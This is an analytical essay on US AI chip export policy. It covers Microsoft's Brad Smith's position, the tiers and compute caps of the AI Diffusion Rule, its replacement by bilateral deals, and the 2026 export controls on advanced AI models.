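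Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that the government might approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The think tank CNAS (2025) had proposed a sensible test: public money should go to strategically important exports that the private market would not otherwise deliver. A data centre in Kenya might pass, but one in Qatar probably would not, since Qatar can pay for its own. In November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) opened the way for tens of billions of dollars' worth of American chips to go to Qatar.

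### Trust and dependence on American suppliers

Smith considers trust the most important American advantage. But customers may fear that a product is insecure or biased and, separately, that the supplier's government will obtain their data or cut them off. American companies have a stronger case on the first concern than on the second.

Many of the officials Capelouto met in Geneva were wary of Chinese models. The makers of these models have not disclosed their training data, and the models' answers can follow the Chinese government's position on sensitive topics. Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe. But Singapore and the Saudi oil company Aramco seem comfortable adapting Chinese models, and open weights let customers change some of what they dislike.

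Fear of being cut off became more concrete in June 2026, when sudden US export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models disrupted companies and governments abroad. Nobody could have cut off access to a Chinese model that users had already downloaded. According to Just Security, India is hedging against heavy reliance on American technology because Washington's export rules have become less predictable.

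European governments already had similar concerns. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has been replacing Microsoft's office software with free alternatives. In April 2025 Smith responded to such worries by promising that Microsoft would go to court against any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. He also promised that it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost in court.

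These promises offer real protection against a sudden shutdown but less against gradual decline, because a backup does not supply new models. Microsoft also remains subject to American law. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach US authorities without French consent. Smith warned CSIS that frayed trade relations could damage trust built over decades. The advantage he relies on depends heavily on how the US government acts, which Microsoft cannot control.

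### Countries that use both

Many importing countries would rather not choose between American and Chinese suppliers. Chinese companies supplied Tanzania's national fibre network and Chinese state loans financed it, but the country's technology commission is developing an AI model that local start-ups can build on either American or Chinese foundations. Southeast Asia's main regional models also draw on both. A country that can credibly threaten to switch suppliers gets better prices and has an alternative if either government restricts supply.

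Hedging requires engineers to learn two sets of tools, and a small ministry may not have enough engineers. Offers that bundle every layer of the stack also make it harder to mix suppliers. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. The US export programme also began with full packages, but since 30 November 2026 companies have been able to apply for support for single deals that cover only part of the stack.

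Sharma expects countries to hedge deliberately between the United States and China, keeping either from winning outright, but only while switching stays easy. If she is right, Washington should worry less about a rising Chinese share of model use than about signs that countries have stopped mixing American and Chinese technology, such as engineers who know only Chinese tools or contracts that tie a model to one company's chips and cloud.

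## Export controls and the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 Smith asked for a "pragmatic" export policy without giving much detail. He became more specific after the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its final week.

The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and in 2023 it began to require licences for some other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Smugglers could still move chips to China through third countries, and Chinese companies could rent compute in data centres abroad. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel gave the example of Malaysia, which had added around three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

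### How the rule worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the rule as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule aimed to keep the most advanced AI away from China and other adversaries, let trustworthy buyers abroad benefit from it, and preserve American leadership. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added that the world's AI should run "on American rails". Smith wanted that too, so he disagreed with the administration mainly about how to achieve it.

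The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the buyer's location. Tier one consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Britain, eleven other European countries, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence. Tier three contained China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, which could expect a refusal, as before. Every other country, including Poland and India, was in tier two.

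The Bureau measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, one of the leading chips at the time, scores about 15,800. Chips could reach a Tier Two country in four ways:

| Route | Who could use it | Limit in TPP | Rough equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small order, no licence | Most buyers | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
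| Ordinary licence | Most buyers | 790 million per country for 2025–27 | 50,000 |
| National authorisation | Approved data centre companies, including those based in Tier Two | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027, per company in each country | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal authorisation | Approved companies based in tier one | A share of the company's own compute | Depends on the company |

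The US government could double a country's cap if its government gave good enough assurances about protecting the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the national allowances so that each company's chips would stay about 12 months behind what the most advanced models needed.

A company with universal authorisation could put at most 25% of its AI compute in countries outside tier one, and at most 7% in any one of them. An American company also had to keep at least half of its compute in the United States.

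These quantitative caps came with qualitative standards for security and use, which applied regardless of the number of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security required authorised companies to count their chips twice a year, stop depending on advanced Chinese chips, and prevent uses that enable repression. Server rooms could not have windows, and sites needed either roving guards or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time.

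The rule also restricted exports of the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models. It exempted open-weight models and placed no new limits on using American models over the internet, so a bank in Warsaw could have used any American chatbot as before.

### Whether the limits would have bound Microsoft

Once Microsoft had universal authorisation, the country caps would not have applied to it, only the company limits. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, chips sent to companies with that status did not count towards a country's cap.

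Suppose an American cloud company owned AI chips equivalent to one million H100s. The rule would have required it to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and allowed it to put up to 250,000 in Tier Two countries altogether, with up to 70,000 (7%) in a single country such as Poland. All buyers using ordinary licences in Poland would have had to share 50,000. The company's limit would have risen as it acquired more chips, but once it reached 7% in Poland, it would have had to install about 13 chips elsewhere for each one it added there.

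Microsoft was unlikely to break the rule on keeping half its compute in the United States, since Smith wrote that the "solid majority" would stay there. It was more likely to reach the 7% limit, in a hub such as India or the Emirates, but that limit left considerable room. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had accumulated chips in the Emirates equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s and had won licences for another 60,400. Together these equal about 26,000 H100s, which would be within the limit for any company with at least 370,000 in total. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 chips of the H100's generation in 2024 alone.

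Smith seems to have thought the rule manageable at first. In *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a podcast from that January, Lennart Heim of the think tank RAND recalled Smith saying he was confident that Microsoft could fully comply. Heim thought the rule was a "fantastic deal" for Microsoft, because smaller cloud companies would struggle to meet the security standards. Smith's later opposition is therefore hard to explain as simple self-interest, although Microsoft would also have gained from having no limits.

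### What Smith asked for

Smith set out his position on Microsoft's blog on 27 February 2025. He wanted the Trump administration to keep the qualitative standards, including the requirement to put chips in certified, secure data centres and the conditions that stop adversaries from using them. He also wanted the Commerce Department to have enough resources to approve exports faster and enforce the rule better. He asked for a simpler text than the 41 pages in the Federal Register, without the quantitative caps or second-tier status for friendly countries such as Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Singapore, India, Indonesia, Israel, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

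He argued that customers in these countries needed to be confident they could buy more compute in future. Otherwise they would look elsewhere, and the rule would become "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector". He also argued that exports support American jobs. Microsoft had just announced a $700 million expansion of its data centres in Poland, which would use generators made in Indiana.

One possible replacement for the caps is a system like the nuclear power treaties that Smith held up as a model in July. Those treaties use international inspections to control what a country does with the technology, but they don't fix how many reactors it may build. Smith wants roughly the same approach for chips.

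One weakness of the comparison is that inspectors can account for uranium by weighing it, whereas a chip's owner can rent it to a stranger over the internet. A chip used to answer customers' questions can also help train a military model later the same day. An agreement on chips would therefore need to cover who uses them as well as where they are.

The rule already contained something similar. A government could double its country's cap by giving assurances, and national authorisations required an agreement between governments. Smith disagreed with the rule's defenders mainly over whether a trusted country should face any numerical limit.

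### The case for the caps

The strongest defence of the caps starts from the claim that compute determines who leads in frontier AI, and that this lead matters more than market share. Heim says AI progress depends on compute, data and algorithms. Of the three, only compute is a physical product that a government can stop at a border. Companies need it to train models and to run them, especially models that reason for a long time before answering.

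In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, sent to the Commerce Department in April 2025, the AI company Anthropic urged the government to keep and strengthen the rule. It cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, since late 2021, American labs had increased their training compute about fivefold a year and Chinese labs threefold. At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese training compute would grow more than fourfold in three years. Anthropic also quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who called the embargo on advanced chips his company's main constraint.

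Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy. It competes with Chinese AI companies and needs enormous amounts of compute, so it would benefit if more chips stayed in the United States and fewer reached its rivals.

This argument justifies keeping chips from China more clearly than it justifies limiting them in Poland. Anthropic gave two reasons for going further. The first was smuggling. Prosecutors in Singapore had alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers with Nvidia chips, which Anthropic linked to DeepSeek. The second was that chips and power equipment were in such short supply that, in Anthropic's view, the industry could not build on the same scale at home and abroad. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has likewise argued that winning depends on who controls the compute, and that selling more chips abroad is a poor measure of it.

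Patel, however, doubted that every chip kept out of Tier Two would end up in an American data centre, because the West was short of data centres. Some chips would go unsold, and to that extent the caps would have reduced the world's supply of American AI without increasing America's own.

The disagreement with Smith rests on different expectations of how AI will matter. If a one-year lead in the most capable models brings decisive military or scientific advantages, as Anthropic expects, protecting that lead justifies losing some customers in Tier Two. If AI spreads over decades, as electricity did, a temporary lead matters less, and lasting customers matter more. Both could be true, in which case the caps need to be tight enough to protect the lead without driving customers away.

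### Objections to the design

Several analysts who shared the rule's aims doubted its design. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* observed that simple restrictions on China and a few other countries had become a "sweeping, interventionist framework" governing where chips could go and how their owners must secure them. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) described it as one of the Biden administration's most ambitious economic policies. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) noted how complex the conditions were for Tier Two countries.

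Janet Egan of CNAS, who was broadly sympathetic to the rule, thought its practical effects would be small at first but that it insulted friendly governments by publicly showing that Washington trusted them less than their neighbours. The tiers split the European Union, with Germany in the first and Poland in the second. Egan also doubted that the Bureau, already short of money, could enforce a worldwide system.

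Heim criticised the tiers as too rigid because the rule gave countries no clear conditions for moving up. He would have liked a published list of requirements for joining the top group. Anthropic also suggested letting countries with strong security and export controls change tiers. A way to move up would have answered much of Smith's complaint about Poland while keeping limits on countries where the risk of smuggling was higher.

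### Whether China could have filled the gap

Smith's "gift to China" argument depends on Chinese suppliers meeting the demand that American limits leave unmet. In early 2025 they had little to offer. Heim estimated that the best Huawei chip on the market was at least four years behind Nvidia's. In a database of about 250 AI models with known hardware, he found two trained on Huawei's chips. A colleague looked for Chinese AI chips in data centres around the world and found few.

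Huawei's limited output was the larger problem. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would stay in China. At the speed Anthropic gives for Huawei's 910C, 200,000 chips would have a total TPP of about 2.5 billion, just over three times the cap for a single country in Tier Two, which had well over 100 countries. Chinese buyers had also ordered 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20s, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market, before Washington restricted it in April. Huawei had little reason to export when so much demand at home was unmet.

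Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. This implies a higher figure for 2025 than Kessler's. But even 600,000 would fill only nine or ten country caps.

Chinese labs still depend on American chips. According to the Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. With its leading labs so short of chips, China is badly placed to supply other countries.

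So backfill with Chinese chips was probably not a serious danger in 2025 or 2026. It could become one later, but the rule set caps only to 2027 and provided for annual reviews, so Washington could have raised them as Chinese output grew. DeepSeek's spread in Africa suggests that Chinese companies could more easily have supplied models, though customers can run those models on American chips.

Smith's point about confidence is stronger. A company planning a data centre needs to know that it can expand for ten years or more, and the rule gave no figures beyond 2027. A customer might therefore start working with Huawei before Huawei had many chips to sell. Nobody can test this against events, because the rule never took full effect.

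### From published limits to private deals

In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Smith thus got his two main requests, an end to the caps and to second-tier status. The formal repeal seems to have lagged, since a copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026 still contained the 25% and 7% limits.

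The administration began negotiating with countries one at a time. It announced an AI deal with the Emirates that same month. Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (2025) reports that in July Smith urged the administration to expand the deal or repeat it elsewhere. Microsoft's new licences for the Emirates followed in September. In November the Commerce Department authorised the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips each for G42 and the Saudi company Humain. A year later it agreed its deal with Qatar.

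IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* describes Trump's export programme as an alternative to the Diffusion Rule that focuses entirely on promotion. The administration also relaxed controls on China itself. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Smith had not asked for this in his February post, and the decision goes directly against the defenders' argument about compute.

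Smith's request to keep the qualitative standards was only partly met. Individual licences and deals can still impose security conditions, but companies no longer have one published set that applies everywhere. Heim and Egan had seen publishing the conditions as one of the rule's main advantages, because officials had previously negotiated them in private. Congress did increase funding for enforcement, raising the Bureau's budget from $191 million to about $235 million for fiscal 2026.

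The disadvantages of deciding case by case became clear in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner anywhere could access its Mythos and Fable models, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Officials cited a cybersecurity risk, and Anthropic had to withdraw the models worldwide. Weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted.

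The Diffusion Rule had deliberately left people abroad free to use American models over the internet. The June order ended that access without warning for customers in every country, including those in tier one. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks. By then, customers had learned that they could lose access. Kerry (2026) argued in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that the order damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

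Smith complained in Geneva that July of "regulation without transparent or complete rules", according to Fortune's *The problem with US AI policy* (2026). "Without rules, businesses can't plan," he added. He had made a similar objection in February 2025, when he said customers could not be sure of future supply. The Diffusion Rule had at least specified customers' limits for three years. Withdrawing it removed the limits Smith disliked but did not bring the predictability he wanted.

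In November 2026 the government again issued a general rule, this time on remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Diffusion Rule had only partly covered this kind of access, mainly by barring authorised companies from letting outsiders train the most advanced models on their chips.

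The new rule is closer to what Smith asked for, because it depends on who uses the chips and doesn't cap how many a friendly country may have. It also partly satisfies defenders of the compute argument, since Chinese labs had been relying on these data centres. But a cloud company in Malaysia must now know who its customers are and how much compute they use, and the Bureau must be able to check this.
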